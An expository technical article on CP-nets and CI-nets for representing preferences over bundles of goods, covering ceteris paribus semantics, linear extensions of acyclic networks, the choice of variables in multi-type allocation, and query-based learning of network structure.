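# CP-nets for preferences over bundles of goods, and how to get a linear order from an acyclic one

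## What a CP-net says about bundles

A CP-net (conditional preference network) is a compact description of an agent's preferences over bundles. A bundle is a complete combination of goods, such as one house with one car. The agent ranks the items of each kind of good separately instead of ranking whole bundles, and gives more than one ranking where the choice of one good changes the taste for another. For example, an agent might prefer white wine to red with fish soup, but red to white with vegetable soup. A directed graph records which goods affect the ranking of which others. Computer scientists developed the formalism to capture the wishes of people who lack the patience to state a full ranking. It builds on a philosophical literature, begun in the 1950s, on the logic of the word "better".

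*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999) gave the first version of CP-nets, under the name CP-network. A forerunner, *A Constraint-Based Approach to Preference Elicitation and Decision Making*, had already developed a graphical model from the same kind of dependence among preferences. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) is the longer, standard account, and most later work uses its definitions. It covers only single decisions under certainty.

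A CP-net addresses the problem of having too many bundles to compare directly. Ten yes/no features make 2^10 = 1,024 bundles and 523,776 pairs of bundles, and each further feature doubles the number of bundles. Suppose instead that the agent ranks only the two values of each feature, and that each of these rankings depends on at most two other features, with no circular dependence. The features can then be listed so that each comes after those it depends on. The first depends on nothing, so it needs one ranking. The second depends at most on the first, so it needs at most two. Each of the other eight needs at most four, one for every combination of values of the two features it depends on. That makes at most 1 + 2 + 8×4 = 35 rankings, each a choice between two values.

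The tables are small only because there are few dependencies. A feature that depends on k yes/no features needs 2^k rows, so if each of the ten features depended on all the earlier ones, the tables would have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 rows. In a worked example from the 2004 paper, a physician states how a computer should display a medical record with six components: a CT image with six display options, two components with three options each, and three with two. There are 432 possible displays, but the full tables have only 42 rows, which Boutilier and colleagues write in 13 lines because many rows agree.

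### Partial and linear orders

Write o ≻ o' for "the agent prefers bundle o to bundle o'". The relation ≻ is a partial order if it is asymmetric (o ≻ o' rules out o' ≻ o) and transitive (o ≻ o' and o' ≻ o'' imply o ≻ o''). A partial order may leave some pairs uncompared. A linear order is a partial order that ranks every pair of distinct bundles. A linear extension of a partial order is a linear order that agrees with every comparison in it.

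Separate rankings of goods typically yield only a partial order over bundles. Suppose an agent prefers house h1 to house h2 whatever the car, and car k1 to car k2 whatever the house. Then h1 with k1 is the best of the four bundles and h2 with k2 is the worst. The two mixed bundles are unranked relative to each other because the agent hasn't said whether a better house matters more than a better car. The partial order therefore has two linear extensions, one for each order of the mixed bundles. The missing comparison matters when somebody else has already taken the best bundle and the agent must accept one of the mixed ones. Decision analysts can supply the comparison by imposing stronger conditions, under which numerical weights on the variables decide the trade-off, but the agent then has to provide the weights.

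When a CP-net leaves two bundles uncompared, the agent's preference between them is unknown, as Laing (2020) stresses in a doctoral thesis on these networks. The agent may have a strong preference that the net's statements don't express. This is different from indifference, where the agent has judged the two bundles equally good.

### All else being equal

Each row of a CP-net is a ceteris paribus statement, a comparison made "all else being equal". In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2009) recalls a conversation with his wife about what to buy for their living room, in which he remarked, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square table that does not differ much from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on. The remark therefore leaves open how a cheap round table compares with a fine square one.

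"Ceteris paribus" can also mean "all else being normal", which differs from "all else being equal" in unusual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a man who prefers red wine to white, ceteris paribus, but not if the red is poisoned and the white is not. Under the equality reading, his statement doesn't cover this case because the two glasses differ in more than colour, while under the normality reading the case is an exception that the statement allows. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything else being equal*, trace the equality reading to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright in the early 1960s and follow its return in computer science in the 1990s. In von Wright's version, preferring p to q means preferring it both when r holds of both and when r holds of neither, for every r that the comparison does not mention. Doyle and Wellman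 (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, brought comparisons of this form to automated planning. Their approach divides the possibilities into classes that agree on the background facts and compares them only within a class.

CP-nets also use the strict equality reading. A row must hold for every setting of the variables it does not mention, however unusual. If an agent would reverse the ranking of wines in even one such setting, the variable that causes the reversal belongs in the condition.

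Hansson's *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) derives preferences between general states of affairs from preferences over complete alternatives. With a CP-net, we instead start from general statements of preference and look for the rankings of complete bundles that agree with them.

### Preferential independence and the definition

Let V = {X₁, …, Xₙ} be the variables, each with a finite set of values. A bundle assigns one value to every variable. Divide V into two sets of variables, X and Y. Then X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all assignments x₁ and x₂ to X and all assignments y₁ and y₂ to Y,

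x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂,

where ≽ means "at least as good as". In words, the ranking of the X-part of a bundle, with the Y-part held fixed, is the same whatever the Y-part is. The conditional version divides V into three sets, X, Y and Z. X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given an assignment z to Z if

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z

for all choices of x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂. If this holds for every z, then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given the variables Z. Boutilier and colleagues take these notions from decision analysis, where they are standard tools for breaking a complicated preference into parts.

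To build a CP-net, the agent names the parents of each variable Xᵢ, which are the variables whose values can change the ranking of Xᵢ's values. Once the parents have fixed values, Xᵢ must be conditionally preferentially independent of all the remaining variables. In the 2004 definition, a CP-net over V consists of a directed graph, called the dependency graph, and one preference table per variable. The graph's nodes are the variables, and an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it affects. The table for Xᵢ contains, for each combination u of values of Xᵢ's parents, a linear order ≻ᵤ of the values of Xᵢ. The definition allows cycles in the graph, which the 1999 version already made explicit.

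The linear order in each row excludes ties. Boutilier and colleagues discuss a more general definition that allows them, but ties can introduce contradictions, and the main results assume strict rankings.

A variable may have several parents that matter only in combination. In one of the 2004 examples, an agent unconditionally prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. The agent prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, because a white one would be too colourless, and a white shirt if they differ, because a red one would be too flashy. The jacket's colour alone doesn't determine which shirt the agent prefers, so the shirt's table needs all four rows. An agent may also name a parent that never affects its preference for the variable's values. Laing calls the arrow from such a parent degenerate, and removing it leaves the preferences unchanged.

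### A dinner in three variables

In another of the 2004 examples, a diner chooses a main course (A), a soup (B) and a wine (C). The diner prefers meat to fish as the main course, does not want two fish courses in one meal, and matches the wine to the soup.

| Variable | Values | Parent | Preference table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main course | a = meat, a' = fish | none | a ≻ a' |
| B, soup | b = fish soup, b' = vegetable soup | A | given a: b ≻ b'; given a': b' ≻ b |
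| C, wine | c = white, c' = red | B | given b: c ≻ c'; given b': c' ≻ c |

The dependency graph is a chain, A → B → C. The main course is preferentially independent of the soup and wine together. The soup depends on the main course but is conditionally independent of the wine given the main course. The wine is conditionally independent of the main course given the soup. The preference tables have five rows in total for eight bundles, a modest reduction at this size.

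Each row compares bundles that differ in just one variable. The row "given a: b ≻ b'" yields two comparisons, one with white wine in both dinners and one with red in both. The single row for the main course yields four, because soup and wine have four possible combinations. Changing one variable to a value that the table ranks higher is an improving flip, and the reverse change is a worsening flip. Formally, an improving flip of a variable X takes a bundle uxy to ux'y, where u gives the values of X's parents, y gives the values of all the other variables, and the table ranks x' above x given u.

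The induced preference graph has one node per bundle and one arrow per improving flip, running from the worse bundle to the better. For the dinner it has eight nodes and twelve arrows:

| Bundle | Dinner | Improving flips lead to |
|---|---|---|
| a'bc' | fish, fish soup, red | a'bc (wine), a'b'c' (soup), abc' (main course) |
| a'bc | fish, fish soup, white | a'b'c (soup), abc (main course) |
| a'b'c | fish, vegetable soup, white | a'b'c' (wine), ab'c (main course) |
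| a'b'c' | fish, vegetable soup, red | ab'c' (main course) |
| ab'c | meat, vegetable soup, white | ab'c' (wine), abc (soup) |
| ab'c' | meat, vegetable soup, red | abc' (soup) |
| abc' | meat, fish soup, red | abc (wine) |
| abc | meat, fish soup, white | none |

A path through the graph is a series of single changes, each for the better. The worst dinner is fish after fish soup with red wine. Changing the wine to white improves it, because white suits the soup. Changing the soup to vegetable then removes the second fish course but leaves the wine wrong. The diner can next either correct the wine and have fish, vegetable soup and red wine (a'b'c'), or change the main course and have meat, vegetable soup and white wine (ab'c). The two branches meet again at meat, vegetable soup and red wine. From there the soup changes to fish soup, and then the wine changes to white to suit it, which gives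 the best dinner. These steps use eight of the twelve arrows, and the other four are shortcuts between bundles that the path already connects.

No path joins the two dinners at the fork, so the diner's statements do not determine which is better. The bundle a'b'c' has the less preferred main course with the right soup and wine, while ab'c has the preferred main course with the wrong soup and wine.

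Variables with more than two values work in the same way, except that a flip may skip over intermediate values. Laing models a traveller's preferences over aeroplane seats with four variables: length of flight, term time or holiday, class of travel, and whether to pay for wi-fi. Class has three values and the others have two each, which gives 24 bundles. Each bundle differs from five others in a single variable (two in class and one in each of the other variables), so the induced graph has 60 arrows. Ten yes/no features give 5,120 arrows, which cover only about one per cent of the 523,776 pairs of bundles. Any other comparison has to follow from a chain of flips.

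The induced graph has one node for every bundle and contains the same information as the tables, so there is little reason to draw it for a large CP-net. It is mainly useful in theory, because questions about what the agent's statements imply become questions about paths in the graph.

### The linear orders that satisfy a network

A linear order of the bundles satisfies a CP-net if it agrees with every row of every table, ceteris paribus. Whenever the table for a variable X ranks x above x' given the values u of X's parents, the order must place uxy above ux'y for every setting y of the other variables. A network is consistent ("satisfiable" in the 2004 paper) if at least one linear order satisfies it.

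Two linear orders satisfy the dinner network, as Boutilier and colleagues show. From best to worst they are:

abc ≻ abc' ≻ ab'c' ≻ ab'c ≻ a'b'c' ≻ a'b'c ≻ a'bc ≻ a'bc'

abc ≻ abc' ≻ ab'c' ≻ a'b'c' ≻ ab'c ≻ a'b'c ≻ a'bc ≻ a'bc'

They differ only in the fourth and fifth places, where the two dinners at the fork change positions.

These are also the two topological sorts of the induced graph. A topological sort lists the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward in the list. The arrows here run from worse to better, so the sort starts with the worst bundle, and reversing it gives the usual best-first ranking. In general, a linear order satisfies a CP-net exactly when it is a topological sort of the induced preference graph.

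A linear order satisfies the network exactly when it respects every arrow of the graph, meaning that it places the bundle at the arrow's head above the bundle at its tail. Suppose first that the order satisfies the network. Each arrow is an improving flip, so some row ranks the new value above the old one given the parents' current values. The order must therefore place the head above the tail. Conversely, suppose the order respects every arrow but violates some row. Then for some u, x, x' and y, the row ranks x' above x given u, but the order places uxy above ux'y. Changing uxy to ux'y is an improving flip, so the graph has an arrow from uxy to ux'y that the order does not respect, which contradicts the assumption.

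Boutilier and colleagues use the second half of this argument as a step in a longer proof. Yaman and desJardins (2012) state the full equivalence in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, and Laing defines a consistent ordering as one that agrees with the paths of the graph.

A directed graph has a topological sort exactly when it contains no directed cycle. If improving flips led from a bundle back to itself, the agent's statements would rank that bundle above itself, and no linear order could satisfy them all. A consistent CP-net therefore has at least one linear order that satisfies it, and often many. By a theorem in the 2004 paper, a CP-net with an acyclic dependency graph is always consistent. The comparisons that follow from its tables form a partial order, as *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) also notes, and the linear orders that satisfy the network are the linear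 extensions of that partial order.

Boutilier and colleagues remarked in 1999 that CP-nets, even cyclic ones, cannot express every linear order, and that simple counting proves it. With three two-valued variables there are eight bundles and 8! = 40,320 linear orders. Even if every variable depends on both of the others, the three tables have only twelve rows in total, each with two possible rankings, so there are at most 2^12 = 4,096 different networks. Each network singles out at most one linear order, so at least 36,224 of the orders, about nine in ten, have no network that singles them out. The true share is higher, because many networks are inconsistent or leave some pairs uncompared, and so single out no order.

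### Likeness to a Bayesian network

A CP-net looks much like a Bayesian network, which represents a joint probability distribution by a directed acyclic graph with a table of conditional probabilities at each node. Dubois, Prade and Touazi write in *Conditional Preference Nets and Possibilistic Logic* that one can view CP-nets as "a qualitative counterpart to Bayesian nets". Both models replace one very large table with a small one for each variable, conditioned only on that variable's parents. Boutilier and colleagues say the two models are alike "on the surface", but that the relation between nodes in a CP-net is generally quite weak by comparison.

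A CP-net's tables determine less than a Bayesian network's, because rankings cannot be multiplied. Multiplying the conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network gives a number for every combination of values, so its tables determine the whole distribution. No calculation turns "meat above fish" and "white above red, given fish soup" into a score for a complete dinner, which is why the two dinners at the fork stay uncompared.

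The arrows in a CP-net also differ from those in a Bayesian network. Probabilistic dependence is symmetric, so a two-node Bayesian network can represent the same distribution with its arrow pointing either way. Preferential dependence can be one-way, as it is for the diner, whose ranking of wines changes with the soup but whose ranking of soups, for a given main course, is the same with either wine. Reversing the arrow from soup to wine would therefore represent different preferences. A Bayesian network is acyclic by definition, whereas a CP-net can contain cycles.

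Many people read the arrows of a Bayesian network as causal, but the arrows of a CP-net only show which preferences depend on which variables. The arrow from soup to wine means that the agent's preference between wines may depend on the soup. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, observes that the directed graphs in the preference literature encode preference rather than causal structure, and are meant to represent whatever dependencies an agent has. Vassend proposes a different kind of graph, in which causal knowledge constrains what an agent should value. For example, the value of taking a headache pill depends on having a headache only if the agent believes that the pill relieves headaches. An agent who learns that it has no effect should drop the dependence. In Vassend's graphs, given a variable's children, which are its direct effects, all other variables except its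 causes are irrelevant to its value. In a CP-net, given a variable's parents, all other variables are irrelevant to the agent's preference over its values. The definition of a CP-net allows any dependencies the agent reports, whether or not they have a causal basis.

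## Choosing the variables: one item of each type, or any set of goods

The first step in building a CP-net is to choose its variables. If every agent receives exactly one item of each type, each type can be a variable whose values are its items. If an agent may receive any set of goods, each good can be a variable with two values, "in the bundle" and "out of the bundle". CP-nets suit the one-item-per-type setting well, but with in/out variables they give almost no information about the preferences of an agent who always wants more goods.

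### One item of each type

Mackin and Xia (2015), in *Allocating Indivisible Items in Categorized Domains*, describe a seminar in which ten students must each receive one of ten discussion topics and one of ten dates. A student may prefer an early date if the topic is easy and a late date if it is hard. Mackin and Xia call a setting with p categories of indivisible items, D₁, …, Dₚ, a categorized domain. In the basic version, there are n agents and n items in each category, and every agent gets exactly one item from each. Later papers, including *Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* (2021), call the categories "types".

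A bundle is an element of the product D₁ × … × Dₚ, so there are n^p bundles. The seminar has 10² = 100, and adding ten rooms as a third type would make 1,000. If the student's ranking of dates depends on the topic but not the reverse, the CP-net needs one ranking of the topics and ten rankings of the dates, one for each topic. If only the difficulty of the topic matters, only two of those ten rankings are different. A type with k parent types needs n^k rankings, each of n items. Five types of ten items each, in a chain, need 1 + 4×10 = 41 rankings for 100,000 bundles.

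Mackin and Xia list other problems of this form, such as assigning a surgeon, a nurse, a room and equipment to a patient, or courses from several subject areas to a college student. Earlier work on allocating several types of resource assumed that items of the same type were interchangeable. In a categorized domain the items are distinct, and an agent may rank the bundles in any order.

In a housing market with several types of items, each agent starts with one item of each type, such as a house and a car, and the agents trade. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* (2016) allows each agent to have a different acyclic CP-net, so one agent's preference over cars may depend on which house they get, while another's preference over houses depends on the car.

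The items can also be divisible. Wang, Sikdar and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Type Resource Allocation with Partial Preferences*, consider two families who divide food and beverages between them and may receive fractions of several bundles. One family might prefer water to milk with rice, but milk to water with wheat. If it also prefers rice to wheat whatever the beverage, its CP-net fixes a linear order, from best to worst: rice with water, rice with milk, wheat with milk, wheat with water.

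However, not every partial order over such bundles comes from a CP-net. Suppose a family knows only that rice with milk is the worst of the four combinations and has no view on the other three. A preference table must rank water against milk when the family has wheat, but this family has no such ranking. Wang and colleagues therefore treat CP-nets as a natural restriction on partial preferences.

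Mackin and Xia link the two ideas because the structure of a categorized domain "naturally allows agents to use graphical languages" such as CP-nets, "which is otherwise hard". With one item of each type, every bundle has the same number of items, so no bundle contains another. Knowing that an agent prefers more goods to fewer therefore doesn't determine any of the rankings, so each row of a table adds information about the agent.

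If an agent may go without a car, "no car" can be an extra value of the car variable. An agent who wants more goods will rank it last in every row, but the order of the actual cars can still vary from row to row. Mackin and Xia's general definition also lets an agent hold several items of one type, since it requires only at least one item per category. This is harder to accommodate because the variable's values are then non-empty sets of items, and a category of ten courses has 1,023 of them.

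### In/out variables when more is better

With m goods and no restriction on what an agent may hold, there are 2^m bundles, including the empty one. Twenty goods give 1,048,576 bundles. An agent's preferences are monotonic if the agent strictly prefers every set of goods to each of its proper subsets. This is a common assumption when the goods are desirable and an agent can ignore any it has no use for.

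If an agent's preferences over sets of goods are monotonic, a CP-net can express only that including each good is better than leaving it out. For any good g and any values of its parents, the corresponding row of g's table compares bundles that differ only in whether they include g. The agent prefers the bundle with g because it contains the other bundle, so every row of every table must be "in ≻ out". Including one good therefore never affects the ranking of another good's two values, and every arrow in the dependency graph is degenerate.

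An improving flip now adds one good to the bundle. A series of improving flips leads from bundle B to bundle A exactly when A contains every good in B and at least one more. The partial order over bundles is therefore set inclusion, which is the same for every monotonic agent. When one bundle contains another, each good is in both, in the larger one only, or in neither. With m goods, that gives 3^m combinations. The two bundles are equal in 2^m of them, so inclusion ranks 3^m − 2^m pairs. With ten goods, it ranks 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or 11 per cent. With twenty, it ranks 0.6 per cent.

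The CP-net does not rank {a} against {b, c}, even if a is a house and b and c are umbrellas. The agent also cannot state that two goods are complements. Suppose the goods are a torch, batteries and a novel. The agent prefers the batteries to the novel if it has the torch, and the novel to the batteries if it doesn't. The table for the batteries can depend on the torch, but it only ranks having batteries against not having them, and having them is better with or without the torch.

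Bouveret, Endriss and Lang conclude in *Conditional Importance Networks* (2009) that conditional preferences over the values of in/out variables are useless for monotonic agents, except possibly when the tables permit ties. Such tables could distinguish goods that the agent strictly wants from goods that make no difference, such as a second umbrella.

In/out variables work normally if the agent sometimes prefers to do without an item. Boutilier and colleagues describe a tool for writing multimedia documents, where an author may want one item to appear if and only if another does not. The table for the first item is then "in ≻ out" when the second is absent and "out ≻ in" when it is present, so the arrow between them represents a real dependence.

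Describing the seminar with in/out variables instead, one for each of the ten topics and ten dates, would be a poor choice. The designer would have to rule out every set except those with one topic and one date, leaving only 100 of about a million. Exchanging one topic or date for another would also change two variables at once, so no row of a table would compare two of the allowed sets.

### Comparing sets of goods directly

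Bouveret and colleagues designed conditional importance networks, or CI-nets, for monotonic preferences over sets of goods. A CI-net is a collection of statements about which goods matter more than which others. A statement has the form

S⁺, S⁻ : S₁ ▷ S₂,

where the four sets have no goods in common. It means that an agent who has all the goods in S⁺ and none of those in S⁻ prefers getting all of S₁ to getting all of S₂, all else being equal. One of their examples, in words, is "if I have a but neither b nor c, I would rather have d than e and f together". If there are two further goods, g and h, this statement gives four comparisons, because the agent may hold neither, either or both of them. The first is {a, d} ≻ {a, e, f}.

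An order satisfies a CI-net if it is monotonic and agrees with every statement in this way. The torch example needs two statements, batteries ▷ novel if the agent has the torch and novel ▷ batteries if not. The comparison between {a} and {b, c} needs one, either a ▷ bc or bc ▷ a.

As in a CP-net, comparisons can follow from a series of worsening flips. Each flip either removes goods from the bundle or applies a statement by replacing S₁ with S₂. A CI-net is consistent exactly when no series of worsening flips leads from a bundle back to itself. If it is consistent, A is better than B exactly when such a series leads from A to B.

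CI-nets can express every strict monotonic preference relation over sets of goods. The proof uses a separate statement for each pair X ≻ Y in which X does not contain Y. The statement's conditions require the agent to have every good that is in both X and Y and no good that is in neither, so it applies only to that pair. For a linear order over the bundles of ten goods, this method produces 465,751 statements, one for each pair in which neither bundle contains the other. A CI-net is short only if the agent's preferences follow broad rules.

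Reasoning with CI-nets is also hard in the worst case. Bouveret and colleagues prove that deciding whether one bundle is better than another is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input and no limit on time. This holds even if every statement is unconditional, or if every statement compares single goods and has only one kind of condition (goods the agent has, or goods the agent lacks). Checking a CI-net for consistency is also PSPACE-complete.

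Part of the proof translates CP-nets with two-valued variables into CI-nets. Each variable becomes a pair of goods, one for each value, and each row of a table becomes a statement that ranks one good of the pair above the other. The translated bundles contain exactly one good from each pair, so each pair acts as a type with two items to choose from. Comparing two bundles is hard because the shortest chain of flips between them can be exponentially long. Bouveret and colleagues suggest looking only for short chains in practice, which may miss some comparisons.

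A quick test for consistency uses a graph that has, for each statement, an arrow from every good in S₁ to every good in S₂. If the graph has no directed cycle, the CI-net is consistent. A CI-net can also be consistent when the graph has a cycle. For example, the two statements about the torch produce arrows both ways between the batteries and the novel, but they never apply to the same bundle. A finer test that takes the conditions into account accepts this example, but it is coNP-complete, and so intractable in general.

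### Ranking single goods

In the simplest CI-nets, called SCI-nets, every statement is unconditional and compares two single goods. *Fair Division under Ordinal Preferences* (Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, 2010) uses the version in which the statements form a complete ranking of the goods. With each bundle's goods listed from best to worst, bundle A is better than a different bundle B if A has at least as many goods and its best good is at least as good as B's best, its second at least as good as B's second, and so on through all the goods in B. Checking this takes polynomial time. Equivalently, A is better if its total weight is higher than B's for every assignment of positive weights that agrees with the ranking.

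With four goods ranked a ▷ b ▷ c ▷ d, the bundle {a, c} is better than {b, d} because a ranks above b and c ranks above d. The bundles {a, d} and {b, c} cannot be compared, because a ranks above b but d ranks below c. With weights of 10, 3, 2 and 1, {a, d} would be better, and with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, {b, c} would be. Of the 120 pairs of bundles, 110 can be compared using the ranking and inclusion together, and 65 using inclusion alone.

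An SCI-net still can't compare {a} with {b, c} when a is the best good, since the smaller bundle has the better item. It can't express the torch example either, because the batteries keep the same place in the ranking whether or not the agent has a torch. If these cases matter, the agent needs some of the longer statements of a full CI-net.

Some goods also come in several copies, so the values "in" and "out" are not enough. Diller and Hunter (2016), in *Encoding monotonic multi-set preferences using CI-nets*, examine how CI-nets can handle such goods.

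### Merging two types into one variable

In the one-item-per-type setting, a designer can replace two variables with a single variable whose values are pairs. The seminar would then have one variable with 100 values, such as "topic 3 on date 7". The student can then say whether a better topic makes up for a worse date, which separate tables don't determine. Merging is also one way to remove cycles from the dependency graph, so the ranking of topics can depend on the date and vice versa.

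Merging also helps an agent who cares only whether two items match. Suppose a family wants water with rice and milk with wheat, and likes the two matching meals equally. If it records a tie between rice and wheat in a separate table for food, the tie applies with either beverage, which leads to a contradiction. Rice with water is better than rice with milk, which is as good as wheat with milk, which is better than wheat with water, which is as good as rice with water, so rice with water would be better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues give an abstract version of this example and suggest using a merged variable or a cyclic network instead. A merged "meal" variable can place the two matching meals above the other two without contradiction, if its table allows ties.

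Merging types makes the tables larger, which Boutilier and colleagues expect will generally make reasoning slower as well. For the seminar, a ranking of 100 pairs replaces eleven rankings of ten items. The increase is greater if the merged types have parents or children. Suppose two types have ten items each, and each type has a different parent, also with ten items. Each type's table has ten rows of ten items, so the two tables have 200 entries in total. The merged variable has both parents, so its table has 100 rows of 100 pairs, or 10,000 entries. If a third type depended on only one of the merged types, its table grows from ten rows to 100, although many of them repeat. Merging all the types would bring back the full ranking of n^p bundles that the CP-net was meant to avoid.

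### Bundles that are impossible or unacceptable

A CP-net ranks even impossible combinations, such as a large car with a house that has no room for it, so the designer has to state separately which combinations are impossible. If the best bundle is impossible, the CP-net may not rank the next two against each other, as with the house and the car. The agent can then say which variable matters more. In an example from *Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences*, a library user prefers fiction to non-fiction and paper to electronic books. The user adds that genre matters more than medium, which places electronic fiction above non-fiction on paper.

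In larger problems, a computer has to search for the best bundle that the constraints allow. The usual algorithms keep a list of candidates and check whether any of them is better than the new one. For CP-nets, this comparison is PSPACE-complete in general, so adding constraints can turn an easy problem into a hard one. A similar problem arises for CI-nets when the agent may take only a fixed number of goods, or only as many as fit in a given volume.

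If the constraint involves just two types, merging them into one variable can be a good solution. The merged variable's values are only the possible pairs, so if 15 of the 100 topic-date pairs are possible, the student ranks just those 15.

A bundle can also be possible but unacceptable to a particular agent. *Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets with Acceptable Bundles* (Sikdar, Adalı and Xia, 2019) studies markets in which each agent has an arbitrary set of acceptable bundles and may hold several items of a type. A CP-net cannot record this set because it only orders bundles, and an agent might accept even the last bundle or refuse all but the first. The agent therefore has to supply the acceptable bundles, or a rule that determines them, alongside the tables.

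### A rule for choosing

If each agent gets one item of each type, the natural variables are the types, with "none" as an extra value where an agent may go without. Merging two types makes sense only if the list of possible pairs is short and the agent either can't rank the items of either type without knowing which item of the other it will get, or cares mainly about how the two match. If agents can receive any set of goods and always want more, it is better to ask for a ranking of the single goods and add CI-net statements where the value of one good depends on another or where one good outweighs several. In/out variables in a CP-net are best kept for items that the agent would sometimes rather not have.

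## Getting the dependencies and tables from an agent

Once the designer has chosen the variables, the agent has to supply the arrows and the rankings. An interviewer (a person or a program) can ask for both directly. If the agent can't describe its dependencies reliably, the interviewer can infer them from comparisons between bundles or from the agent's past choices. Comparisons work well when the two bundles differ in a single variable, but learning is much harder when they differ in several.

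### Direct questions

For each type, the interviewer asks which other types could change the agent's ranking of its items, and then asks for one ranking per combination of the parents' values. Suppose a student is to receive one of three topics and one of three dates. There are two questions about dependence: could the topic change the ranking of dates, and could the date change the ranking of topics? If the student answers no to both, two rankings complete the CP-net. If the topic matters for the dates, the student gives four:

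| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rank the topics | t1 ≻ t2 ≻ t3 |
| Rank the dates, given t1 | d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3 |
| Rank the dates, given t2 | d1 ≻ d2 ≻ d3 |
| Rank the dates, given t3 | d3 ≻ d2 ≻ d1 |

If the student answers yes to both, the dependency graph has a cycle, and the designer must check the tables for consistency before using them.

Ranking three items takes at most three pairwise comparisons, so filling in the tables takes at most six comparisons without the arrow and twelve with it. Ranking all nine bundles takes at least 19 in the worst case, because there are 9! = 362,880 possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those that remain. The tables need fewer comparisons, but they leave some pairs of bundles unranked. The difference grows with the number of items. With ten topics and ten dates, an efficient procedure fills in the tables with at most 44 comparisons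 without the arrow and 242 with it, while ranking the 100 bundles takes at least 525 in the worst case.

The weak point of this method is the question about dependence. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010) note in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* that in practice nobody knows the dependency graph in advance, so the interviewer can't just fill in the tables. A product description may also have thousands of variables, only a few of which matter to the agent.

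The wording of the question matters too. The earlier agent, who wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white one if they differ, could truthfully say no when asked whether the jacket's colour decides the shirt. A better question is whether changing the jacket, with everything else held fixed, could ever change the preferred shirt.

### Two answers that reveal a parent

A swap is a pair of bundles that differ in exactly one variable. Swap comparisons are enough to determine the whole CP-net, and they are easier for an agent to make than other comparisons. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives the example of a laptop buyer, who may struggle to choose between two laptops if each has a good feature that the other lacks, but can easily compare two that are identical except for one feature.

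Two swap comparisons can reveal a parent. The student in the table prefers d1 to d3 with topic t1, and d3 to d1 with topic t3. Only the topic differs between the two comparisons, so the topic must be a parent of the date. Alanazi and colleagues call two such comparisons a conflict pair. Every parent that affects the ranking has at least one such pair.

If several variables change between the two questions, a binary search finds a parent among them. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with meat, fish soup and fruit at an indoor table, but red with fish, vegetable soup and cake on the terrace. The interviewer first changes two of the four differences, the dessert and the table, and asks about meat, fish soup and cake on the terrace. The diner still prefers white, so the reversal must come from changing the main course, the soup or both. The interviewer then changes only the soup, and the diner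 prefers red, so the soup is a parent. Each question halves the candidates, so a search among n variables takes about log₂ n questions. The method also works if the wine has several parents, but each search finds only one of them.

### How many questions an acyclic network needs

Koriche and Zanuttini study two kinds of question. In a membership query, the interviewer asks whether the agent prefers one bundle to another. In an equivalence query, the interviewer presents a complete CP-net, and the agent either confirms it or gives a comparison on which the net is wrong. They prove that r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries are enough to learn an acyclic CP-net with yes/no variables, where r is the number of rows, e the number of arrows and n the number of variables. All the comparisons can be swaps.

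In the main example, a domestic robot picks evening clothes for Susan, who changes one item if she dislikes the result. At first the robot knows only that she prefers a black jacket to a white one. One evening the white trousers are dirty, so it picks black ones, with a black jacket and a white shirt. Susan changes the shirt for a red one, and the robot records "red ≻ white". The next time, only the white trousers are clean. The robot picks the red shirt, and Susan changes it for a white one, which conflicts with her first correction. The next morning the robot asks two questions and learns that the trousers are a parent of the shirt. It then splits the shirt's row in two, one for each colour of trousers. The jacket is also a parent of the shirt, but the robot cannot learn this until Susan wears the white jacket.

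Susan's full network has six rows and two arrows among six variables, three of which don't matter to her. The bound is therefore nine equivalence queries and six membership queries. With 1,000 variables, 997 of them irrelevant, the bound would still be nine equivalence queries, but 20 membership queries.

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no method can identify every acyclic network from a polynomial number of equivalence queries alone, even if every correction is a swap. Suppose one of 1,024 variables has ten parents, and its ranking reverses only when all ten take a particular value. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ possible sets of parents, and each correction may exclude only a tiny fraction of them.

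Researchers disagree about whether people can answer equivalence queries at all. Koriche and Zanuttini treat any wrong prediction about the agent's behaviour as a correction, as with Susan's shirts. Alanazi and colleagues reply that a shop tries to predict a customer's favourite product, not the customer's preference between two arbitrary ones, and that nobody can check a whole CP-net by reading it. The robot's method seems to need an agent who changes one item at a time.

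Alanazi and colleagues therefore use membership queries alone. If every variable has two values and at most one parent, the interviewer asks about each variable in two test settings that differ in all the other variables. The variable has no parent if the two answers agree, and if they conflict, a binary search finds the parent. For n variables and e arrows, this takes at most about 2n + e log₂ n questions. The three-variable dinner described earlier has twelve swaps, but eight questions are enough: two for each variable and one for each of the two arrows.

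Two opposite settings can miss variables that matter only in combination. The agent who matches clothes prefers a red shirt both with a black jacket and black trousers and with a white jacket and white trousers, so these two settings don't reveal that the shirt preference depends on the jacket and trousers. If a variable may have up to k parents, then for every set of k other variables, the test settings must include every combination of their values. For ten yes/no variables and k = 2, six settings per variable are enough. That makes 60 questions, plus at most 17 searches of up to four questions each, for a total of at most 128 questions, compared with 5,120 possible swaps.

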